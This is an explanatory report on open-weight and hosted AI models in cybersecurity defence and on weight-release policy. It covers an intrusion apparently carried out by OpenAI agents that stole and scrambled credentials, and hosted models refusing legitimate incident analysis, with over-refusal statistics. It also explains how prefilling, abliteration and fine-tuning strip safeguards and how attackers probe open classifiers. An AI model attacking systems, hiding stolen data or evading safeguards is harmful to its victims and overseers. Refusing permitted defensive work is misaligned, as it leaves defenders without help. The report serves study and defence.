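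The agents seem to have targeted only the test answers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets with apparent links to hacking benchmarks.

### What Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2

A language model helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of these alerts exposed the intrusion. The disclosure doesn't name that model. Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026) credits GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack, but Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the later analysis.

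According to noze, several security tools picked up signs of the attack, but the alarm came late because Hugging Face's systems neither connected the signs nor rated them as serious enough at the time. The two busiest days of the attack, 11 and 12 July, were a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

While stopping the intrusion, staff recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside server the agents had used as a base. The logs helped them reconstruct about 17,600 actions. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of these actions had failed. The investigators therefore had to pick out the ones that mattered. They also needed a complete list of the credentials the agents had copied, because any they failed to revoke might let an intruder back in.

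The agents had compressed data, scrambled it with a key and split it into pieces, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the key.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with two of Anthropic's hosted models, Claude Opus and Fable, but they "refused a large part of that work". It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers and deciphered most of the scrambled data. Its analysis agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data or credentials left the company's systems.

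This kind of analysis requires serious hardware. Hugging Face used a quantised copy of GLM-5.2, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. A model with 700 billion weights needs about 1,400 gigabytes at the common precision of 16 bits per weight. At four bits, it needs

700 billion × 4 / 8 = 350 billion bytes,

or 350 gigabytes, plus some working memory. That is still far more than an ordinary office computer has. Hugging Face already ran AI models for a living, but a hospital or small business would probably have to rent suitable machines. If it rented them from a cloud company, the logs would leave its premises, though they would not go to the model's developer.

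### Why hosted models refuse defensive work

Guardrail lockout occurs when a hosted model refuses legitimate defensive work because it resembles an attack. Attack logs contain the attacker's exact commands, so an investigator who pastes in a command and asks how it works may send almost the same text as a criminal who wants to use it. A classifier given only this text has little basis for telling them apart.

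The investigator can explain the purpose of the request, but an impostor could give the same explanation. The hackers who used Claude Code in September 2025 got its help by posing as legitimate security testers. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that such deception has made AI companies wary of relaxing their safeguards. At the time of the report, Anthropic's Fable 5 passed questions about cybersecurity to an older model, and GPT-5.6 Sol had protections designed to block cybersecurity work.

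A provider may be right to refuse even if most of the people who send a certain kind of request are defenders. Suppose that a fraction *p* of them are attackers, that helping an attacker does harm *H*, and that helping a defender does good *B*. Answering does more good than harm on average only if

(1 − p)B > pH.

If 1% of the requests come from attackers, the provider should answer unless the harm from helping one attacker is more than 99 times the benefit of helping one defender. An explanation of a common piece of malware would easily pass this test, but a working exploit for software that millions of people use might not. The provider can reduce the share of requests that come from attackers by finding out who its customers are, without changing the model.

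*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse to help defenders. It examined 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 6.6%.

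The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But judging by the overall refusal rate, only about 5% of requests contained such words, and they accounted for only about one in eight refusals. The researchers could predict refusals fairly well from a numerical summary of a request's meaning, but hardly better than chance from the presence of attack words and claims of authorisation. The models therefore seem to have reacted to a general resemblance to harmful requests, so avoiding a few suspicious words would solve only part of a defender's problem.

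The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that didn't. When Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorisation from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same. The researchers suggest that models learn to associate such claims with jailbreaks. The refusal rate reached 50% when a request contained both a claim of authorisation and an attack word, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

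Refusal rates also depended on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure, 34.3% about analysing malware and 18.9% about responding to incidents, but none about analysing logs. Hugging Face's work was a kind of log analysis, yet Claude refused much of it, probably because the logs were full of working attack code, which many ordinary logs don't contain.

These exact rates shouldn't be applied to current models, because all three models date from 2024. The researchers used automatic text matching to identify refusals, and they counted evasive or vague answers as refusals. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the same 12.2% as outright refusals, which doesn't match how the researchers counted them. The share of outright refusals was probably lower.

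A refusal matters more when an AI agent is doing the work. A person can reword the request or do the task by hand, whereas an agent may stop or skip a step without anyone noticing. If an investigation needed ten requests and the model refused each with a probability of 18.9%, the chance of getting through without a refusal would be

(1 − 0.189)¹⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or 12%. Refusals of related requests tend to occur together, so the real chance would probably be higher, but some investigations need thousands of requests.

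### How much does one incident prove?

Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that guardrail lockout can disrupt a real investigation. It is consistent with the students' experience and SaferAI's failure to finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7. The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence about which model defenders should use, because the company did not report comparing GLM-5.2 with a hosted model with relaxed safeguards. It estimated that AI analysis took hours where its usual methods would have taken days, but a stronger hosted model might have been faster still or made fewer mistakes.

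GLM-5.2's reconstruction seems to have been broadly right. OpenAI's later report describes the same malicious dataset, the same method of running commands and similar dates. OpenAI could check these details against its own records of the agents, but it had also contributed to Hugging Face's technical report, so the accounts aren't fully independent.

Some reports exaggerated GLM-5.2's role. CNA wrote that Hugging Face had used it to "rein in" the agent, but the model's documented work was analysis. According to noze, the agent's last recorded action came after the security team had cut network access. GLM-5.2 was still valuable, because a list of stolen credentials helps keep an intruder out, but Hugging Face did not show that the model stopped the attack.

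Hugging Face also has an interest in the lesson people draw from the case. It makes its money from open AI, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, had previously opposed US restrictions on open models. He told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". In its more cautious written disclosure, the company advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

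Others, including Ng (2026) in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, used the case to argue against restrictions. Ng contrasted the closed model that launched the attack and the closed models that failed to help the victim with an open model that did help. Ng is right about the defence, but the attack is poor evidence against hosted models as customers use them, because OpenAI was running an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. An open-weight model of equal ability could also have behaved the same way.

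GLM-5.2 answered in this case because its refusals in this area were weak. CAISI had found that it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state a criminal purpose. A hosted service with equally permissive rules would also have answered, without publishing any weights. Keeping the logs in house was a separate benefit that did require the ability to run the model privately.

Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that refusals slow defenders down but not attackers. Talos is the research arm of a company that sells security products, but the imbalance is real when attackers have an unrestricted model good enough for the job. It is smaller for tasks that only the best hosted models can do, because attackers face those models' safeguards too. Capable open-weight models therefore help create the imbalance, but they also give defenders a way around it.

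### Trusted access as an alternative

Trusted access programmes for vetted defenders include OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Glasswing, through which selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Vetting addresses the cause of guardrail lockout more directly than a better classifier could, because anyone can type "I am an authorised investigator", but a criminal would find it harder to obtain an approved account. The provider can also keep monitoring the account and withdraw access if someone misuses it.

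The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the incident. OpenAI announced the admission on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. Even next-day approval would have been slow, since the agents had needed less than 13 hours to go from one server to administrative access. Defenders can avoid this delay by applying before an incident, just as Hugging Face advises them to test an open-weight model beforehand.

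Joining OpenAI's programme wouldn't have solved the problem Hugging Face described, either, because the models that refused were Anthropic's. A defender who wants to choose between hosted models from different providers has to meet each provider's requirements separately.

Providers also have to decide who counts as a defender. A large bank can easily prove that it has a security team, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or a small company in a country the provider doesn't serve, may find it much harder to qualify. Delangue argued that all defenders need powerful models, "not just a few selected ones". But admitting more defenders increases the provider's risk, because anyone who stole an approved account's key could use the less restricted model until the provider noticed.

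An investigator using a hosted model still has to send the evidence to the provider. Removing credentials from the logs first would help, but in Hugging Face's case a simple search would have missed three-quarters of them because they were scrambled, so the company needed a capable model to find them. Investigators can safely share a stolen credential once it has been revoked, but they first have to know it was stolen. If Hugging Face had used an OpenAI model before anyone knew who was responsible, it would have sent its evidence to the company whose agents had carried out the attack.

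Customers can also lose access to a hosted model for reasons unrelated to them. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block the distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports that someone had jailbroken Fable. A downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would keep working through a dispute like that.

| | Ordinary hosted account | Trusted access | Open-weight model on the defender's machines |
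|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of defensive work | Can block an investigation | Less likely | Depends on the model; the defender can remove refusals |
| Who receives the evidence | The provider | The provider | Nobody outside |
| What the defender needs in advance | An account | The provider's approval | Suitable hardware and a tested installation |
| Available ability | Strong, but with cyber work restricted | Often the strongest | Several months behind the best hosted models |
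| Response to misuse | The provider can end access | The provider can end access | Nobody can withdraw the model |

Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA that American companies should replace uniform refusals with controlled access. Controlled access would help most organisations that can plan ahead and are willing to share their data. An organisation that handles very sensitive evidence has a good reason to prepare an open-weight model as well. A defender could also combine the two, using GLM-5.2 to find and remove credentials before sending the harder technical questions to a stronger hosted model.

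### Open-weight classifiers around hosted models

A company that builds a product on a hosted model can put its own classifier in front of the model. For example, a bank whose customer chatbot runs on Claude can check each message on its own servers and block account numbers, abuse or attempted jailbreaks before they reach Anthropic. It can check the replies too. If the classifier is open-weight, the bank can also study the classifier's mistakes, train it on the bank's own examples and keep using the same version.

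Meta's Llama Guard sorts text into categories of harm. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead reasons about whether a message breaks a policy written by the user, so a company can change its rules without retraining the model. Mistral's newer Shieldstral checks both text and images against rules written in plain language. The Next Web reports Mistral's claim that this small model matches others seven times its size, but cites no independent test.

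The classifiers that researchers have tested vary widely in how many jailbreaks they stop. In the tests by Du and colleagues, Llama Guard stopped only about half of the jailbreaks that worked without it. WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which are also open-weight, stopped nearly all of them but slowed every request. A company therefore can't assume that a given classifier will protect it, and the most effective one may be too slow for a live conversation.

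Attackers can adapt to a classifier more easily when its weights are public. They can download Llama Guard and search privately for wording that it fails to recognise, which they can't do with a provider's secret classifier. A company can make this harder by training its copy on private examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, it can also keep its policy secret, so attackers with the same weights don't know exactly which rules the classifier is applying. Neither measure removes the weakness, so an open-weight classifier is safer as an addition to the provider's private safeguards than as a replacement for them.

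False alarms are a further problem, because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999. The share of flagged requests that were really harmful would be

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.09,

or 9%. A hosted provider has to choose a level of caution that suits millions of customers. A company that runs its own classifier can choose stricter settings for the public and looser ones for its security staff, whom it already knows. This reduces lockout from the company's own filter, but has no effect on the provider's.

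### Finding flaws in code

Defenders can use open-weight models to look for flaws in private source code without sending the code to an AI company. Cisco has released a family of open-weight models called Antares for this purpose. The Next Web's report gives no figures for how many flaws the models find.

*Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, by Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini and published by the security company Hacktron, is a more informative comparison of general models. It tested eight of them on Fider, a web application for collecting and voting on feedback. Without internet access, the models had to search Fider's older code for 15 flaws that its developers had recently fixed. The fixes came out after the models' stated training cutoffs, so the models were unlikely to have memorised them.

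All eight models ran in Hacktron's software, which guides a model through the code and checks its findings. The researchers also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, the programming tools made by the models' developers.

| Model | Access | Tool | Flaws found, out of 15 | High or critical flaws found, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | Hacktron | 11 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hosted | Hacktron | 11 | 6 |
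| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hosted | Hacktron | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 | Open-weight | Hacktron | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | Hacktron | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Hosted | Codex | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | Hacktron | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 | Open-weight | Hacktron | 6 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Hosted | Claude Code | 5 | 4 |
| MiniMax M3 | Open-weight | Hacktron | 3 | 2 |

The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4, found three fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 but only one fewer of the serious ones. The serious flaw it missed let an attacker take over an account without logging in, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash found it. A company with a critical product would therefore have had good reason to use a hosted model, or more than one model.

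The choice of tool mattered as much as the choice between the better models. GPT-5.5 found 11 flaws with Hacktron's software and seven with Codex. GLM-5.2 also found seven with Hacktron's software. Hacktron chose the target and ran the test, and it benefits from this result because it sells the software.

Opus 4.8's poor result may be another case of guardrail lockout. Pedhapati and colleagues suspected that its safeguards had interfered, but they also thought it might have rejected correct findings as it reasoned. They were particularly worried about a model that does security work badly without openly refusing. After a refusal, a defender knows to try another model, but a short list of flaws may lead them to think the code is safe.

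Fifteen flaws in one small application are too few to rank the models reliably. Two competing AI tools, XBOW and Aikido, had found the original flaws, so the test favours models that find the same kinds of flaws as those tools. A model got no credit for finding a serious flaw they had missed. The scores also leave out false alarms, which can take up more of a small security team's time than the real flaws. The test is fair evidence that open-weight models can do useful security reviews, but not that any of them is nearly as good as GPT-5.5 in general.

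Open-weight models can also find important flaws in larger targets. Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 uncovered an unpublished flaw in Firefox, which Mozilla then fixed. Hosted models have produced more such results so far. Claude apparently found many of the 1,400 flaws fixed in Microsoft's October 2026 update, and the July intrusion led to fixes in Artifactory. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that JFrog credited OpenAI staff with finding eight of the flaws it fixed in one new version.

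Attackers can exploit a flaw until people install the fix. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that this was overstated because attackers adapt faster than their victims. In his example, reported by The Next Web, a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. Giving both the same model could therefore help the gang sooner. The hospital would gain more if its software developers used the model to find flaws before release, because it would then have no urgent fixes to install.

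### Safety research that needs weights

Researchers can measure a hosted model's refusals by sending it questions, as Campbell and colleagues did. They need deeper access to study what happens inside a model when it refuses or to test a new training method. With an open-weight model, anyone can do both without a provider's permission.

Providers can apply results from open-weight models to hosted ones. For example, AnchorRep training made open-weight models resist jailbreak suffixes, and a provider could try it on its own hosted model. The provider would have to measure the effect again, because the method may work less well on a larger model with different training.

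Researchers can use open-weight models to develop activation classifiers, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal numbers. They can record those numbers while the model handles harmful and harmless requests, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. That classifier wouldn't work on Claude, because Claude's internal numbers have different meanings, but Anthropic could follow the same procedure with Claude to train one that does.

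Attacks sometimes transfer from open-weight models to hosted ones more easily than defences do. Nie and colleagues used open-weight image encoders to make altered pictures that also misled commercial models. Providers can add such pictures to their tests and training without giving the researchers access to the commercial models' weights. Criminals can use the published method too, but without the research, providers might not have known that their models shared this weakness.

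Open-weight models also make research easier to repeat. Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so outsiders can no longer check the refusal rate that Campbell and colleagues measured for it, but anyone can still download Llama 3.3 and run the same requests. Researchers can therefore use Llama 3.3, but not the hosted models in that study, as a fixed baseline for testing whether refusals have become more or less accurate since 2024.

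Providers can offer some of these benefits without publishing weights. OpenAI, for instance, worked with the research organisations METR and Redwood Research on an assessment of how its agents behaved during the July intrusion. This let outsiders study the behaviour of a model that OpenAI never intended to release. However, the provider decides who gets such access and what they can examine, so this approach works best for questions that the provider also wants answered.

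## Can weights be published in a way that limits misuse?

A developer can make published weights harder to misuse, but nobody has found a way to make them safe against someone with money, skill and the right data. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has best withstood attempts to undo it, but even that protection would probably cost under $100 to remove from the models researchers have tested. Filtering the data suits biology much better than hacking, because hacking draws on the same abilities as ordinary programming. The developer can change little once the weights are out, so it must take most precautions before release.

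### Filtering the training data

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across a large collection of text. Developers can filter dangerous text out of this collection before pretraining, so the model can provide less of that information if someone later removes its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Checking every document with an AI model would have taken a lot of computing, so the researchers began with a list of technical terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier could then check the rest and keep those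 about ordinary biology, but the strictest version of the filter skipped this step and removed them all. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a version in which the models judged each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

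O'Brien and colleagues then played the attacker and fine-tuned the filtered models on scientific text about the missing subjects. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually give way within a few hundred steps. This was strong resistance by the standards of the field, but the attack used little text compared with pretraining:

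305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.0006,

or 0.06%. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in rented computing. The attacker would also need to know how to fine-tune a model and have a suitable collection of text, which may be harder to get than the computing.

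Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, got a similar figure in an experiment with protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. When the researchers left viral proteins out of the training data, a model with 3 billion weights became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses but stayed just as good with other proteins. One family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, so filtering the data may have much less effect on predictions for other viruses. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences cost $47 to $79 and restored the model's ability to predict viral proteins.

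Filters had more effect on larger models and cost more to remove from them. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of weights, undoing a filter on a model of GLM-5.3's size, about 250 times larger, would cost between $12,000 and $20,000. That would stop many amateurs but few governments. The estimate is a rough guess based on a different kind of model.

A weak filter on training data may achieve nothing. Before training gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o and removed roughly half the text from several biology datasets. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't publish how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to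 tell why some filters work and others fail.

Strict filters also deprive honest biologists of a useful tool. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes giving the public a filtered model and vetted users a complete one, which the developer could make by training the filtered model further on the missing material. The proposal concerns hosted models, but a developer could also publish the filtered weights and host the complete version. The paper predicts that the same training would be "quite expensive" for an attacker, which doesn't fit Maiwald and colleagues' estimates for small models. Maiwald and colleagues also describe a way to get both versions from a single training run. Training confines the dangerous knowledge to a small group of weights, and the developer deletes that group from the public copy.

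### Why hacking is harder to filter out

Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that filters work best when they cover a whole field of science or engineering, and less well on very narrow topics or on tendencies such as writing abusive text. Hacking isn't a separate field, because it relies on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Writing, repairing and breaking into a browser all require understanding how it manages memory, so a model that had never seen this material would be a poor programmer.

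OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that hacking depends heavily on general ability. The model usually failed because of mistakes that would have spoiled any long task. It misjudged how long a command would take, struggled with its tools or gave up on a promising idea. A model that became better at long programming jobs would presumably make fewer of these mistakes, even without more training on hacking.

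GLM-5.3 may be an example of cyber ability growing unexpectedly from training after pretraining. On its *GLM-5.3* page at Hugging Face, Z.ai attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to this later training, and writes that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as it increased that training. The example is imperfect because Z.ai had also deliberately trained the model to find flaws. According to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model's skill at building exploits was what exceeded the company's plans. Whether or not the gains were planned, a filter on the pretraining text wouldn't have affected the training that produced them.

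Moonshot tried removing cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model kept most of its skill on the company's own hacking benchmark. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' filter reduced scores on one of their biology tests to the level of guessing, although the two tests are too different to compare exactly.

A successful filter would also hurt defenders, who need a model that can recognise exploitable flaws as much as attackers do. A developer that wants a good programming model with less hacking skill might do better to leave practice in building exploits out of the training than to filter out texts about hacking. Somebody else could add that practice later, though, unless the weights resisted further training.

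### Training a model to resist changes

Researchers have tried to build that resistance into the weights. A method called TAR rehearses the attack during training. The developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how much dangerous ability it brings back, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less. In simplified form, the method looks for weights θ that minimise

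U(θ) + λ · D(A(θ)).

Here *U* measures the model's errors on ordinary work, *A*(θ) is the set of weights after the simulated attack, and *D* measures how dangerous those weights are. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance.

A real attacker can use different data, train for longer or change the settings, and the developer can't simulate every combination. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier studies had also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent.

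O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking as an alternative to filtering the training data. Circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its internal numbers when a request touches a forbidden subject. It stopped the model from answering questions about dangerous biology even when the model was given the relevant paper's summary, which filtering did not. However, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly destroyed this protection, while filtering survived, so a company might remove circuit breaking by accident while adapting a model to its own documents. Using both methods gave the best protection, but no combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the relevant text. The researchers point out that someone able to look up such text may not gain much from the model.

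They also tried teaching models false biology. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often improved the models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them better at guessing.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by intervening during pretraining. They removed medical text from the main training data and, at intervals, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. A model with 1 billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. However, the model was small, and medical text was only a stand-in for dangerous material. If the same factor applied to O'Brien and colleagues' models, the $50 attack would cost about $1,000, which many criminals could still afford.

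An attacker may not need to change the weights. Anyone running a private copy of a model can write the first words of its answer, and a model that appears to have begun complying will often continue. More than 20 variations of this method, known as prefilling, were consistently effective against all the major open-weight models of early 2026. Some reasoning models resisted the generic variations but not those tailored to them. Filtering the training data offers some protection, and much more than built-in refusals do, because prefilling cannot draw out facts the model never learned.

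### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't prevent people from altering its model can alter it first to see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in 2025, using a method that Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI called malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with expert knowledge and more than $1 million to spend on computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

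They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate to nearly zero with no loss of general ability. To improve its biology skills, they then trained it to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory instructions with deliberate errors for it to find. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

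The altered model improved considerably at biology, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still scored below OpenAI's hosted model o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, and worse than human experts at correcting laboratory instructions. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. The hacking practice made little difference. Without hints, the altered model failed in all five simulated networks, as did o3 and the original gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. That might be practical for an attacker working in private, but not for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

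OpenAI had already judged o3 below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach High in biology or hacking even after this training. This conclusion contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

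This was a much better test than counting the refusals of an unaltered model, and OpenAI used its strongest training methods. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the attack left out some things a determined opponent might try. The hacking exercises included no real zero-days, the model worked with fairly simple tools, and the researchers did not restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out.

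The test could also measure only what attackers could do with the methods of 2025, while the weights will remain available as methods improve. Z.ai reports that further training, without a new base model, more than doubled the ExploitBench score from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Another organisation with Z.ai's skill and resources could in principle have achieved something similar with GLM-5.2's published weights. A developer should therefore want a margin between the worst result in its tests and the level it considers unacceptable.

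OpenAI also argued that the release would add little risk because other open-weight models already performed about as well on most biology tests. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but every release raises the baseline for the next comparison. If each new model were 5% more capable than the best one already public, ten releases would increase capability by 63%, although each step would look small. Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

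### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after announcing the model in August 2026. Axios reports that the company wanted time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying weights. Concordia AI had written a risk framework with Z.ai, so he is well informed but not entirely independent.

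Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. It also published a record of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. It offered to scan other projects' code as well. According to eWeek, Z.ai restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted partners and trained the model to reject malicious requests.

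The delay applied only to the larger model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists prices for using that model through Z.ai's own service while the weights were still unpublished. The article also reports that Z.ai had already published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which Anthropic's researchers later used to build their Chrome exploit. An attacker who wanted to run a model privately could therefore use Flash without waiting for the larger one.

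Z.ai published the full model's weights about two weeks after the announcement, as promised. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai said it had spent the time on safety evaluation and hardening. The model's Hugging Face page has a long table of capability scores but no results from this safety work, so outsiders can't judge from it what changed. Other developers published altered copies within days. Anthropic's tests, in which abliteration removed nearly all of the model's refusals, suggest that any hardening did little to stop people who had the weights. Z.ai had acknowledged at the launch that it wouldn't be able to control how those people modified or used the model.

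### What still works after the first download

A staged release is most useful if the developer is prepared to cancel publication of the weights. Z.ai announced a publication date in advance, which would have made cancelling more embarrassing. Once anyone has a copy of the weights, the delay can help only through what people learned or fixed before it ended.

Early access for defenders has a more lasting effect, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whoever later gets the model. The benefit depends on how quickly software developers work. Suppose they take an average of *T* days to fix a reported flaw, and that an unfixed flaw has the same chance of being fixed each day. The share they have fixed after *d* days is approximately

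1 − e^(−d/T).

As an illustration, if developers take an average of 30 days to fix a flaw, they would fix 37% of the flaws in two weeks and 95% in 90 days. Z.ai may have reported many of the flaws well before the announcement, which would have given developers longer, but users also have to install the fixes. Early access doesn't help with flaws that defenders fail to find before the weights come out.

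The limits on access lose their force at publication too, since anyone Z.ai turns away from its hosted service can download GLM-5.3 instead.

A licence applies to every copy, but the developer can enforce it only against people it can identify and is willing to sue. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. The newsletter Interconnects reports that GLM-5.3's licence adds a condition for companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $10 billion in any 12 months, it must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model commercially. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence works much like MIT's for everyone else, and GLM-5.3-Flash doesn't have the condition.

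The condition therefore applies to very large companies, which already have security teams and reputations to protect. A ransomware gang will ignore it, and a small hosting company that monitors nothing is exempt. Hosting companies are still a sensible target for licence terms, because GLM-5.3 is too large for most people to run themselves. When Epoch AI used hosted services to build its Firefox attacks, no provider intervened. A licence that required every host to look for such use might achieve more, if Z.ai checked for compliance and enforced the terms.

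Casper and colleagues, four of whom worked at the UK AI Security Institute, list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. They accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only try to make the attack too burdensome. Undoing a filter on a small model costs $50 to $80, which is far from burdensome. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from less text, need stricter filters, or whether a model can infer dangerous facts from harmless documents. Filters must work in all the languages on the web, and a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of an expensive training run.

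Developers also have few ways to find out what happens to a model after release. The GLM-5.3 page on Hugging Face recorded about 410,000 downloads in a month and listed 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. These numbers don't show how many people run the model or what they use it for, and they leave out copies that people share elsewhere.

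## What are the arguments for and against publishing weights?

Both sides of the debate accept that a developer can't recall published weights, and that defenders benefit from models they can run themselves. They disagree about which matters more for the most capable models, and about whether a developer should have to test a model's dangers before publishing its weights. A release does little extra harm if the model is no better than those attackers already have, but it could do a lot if it gives them a new ability while many software flaws remain unfixed. By late 2026, governments had largely left the decision to developers.

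### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the additional risk to society from publishing a model's weights. Suppose criminals carry out 1,000 serious break-ins a year with existing tools, and a new open-weight model would raise this to 1,050. The marginal risk is 50 break-ins a year, even if the criminals use the new model for all 1,050.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a six-step test. An assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that would exist without open-weight models, and describes the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, judges how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The paper applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The risks in those six may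 have been real, but the studies didn't show that open-weight models had increased them.

For example, the researchers judged that open-weight models posed a low marginal risk when used to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had good tools for this, and defenders could use the same models to find flaws first. Hosted models weren't clearly safer, because a provider can't easily tell whether someone looking for flaws means to fix or exploit them. The researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open-weight model. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, where open-weight models had already done considerable harm and defence looked difficult.

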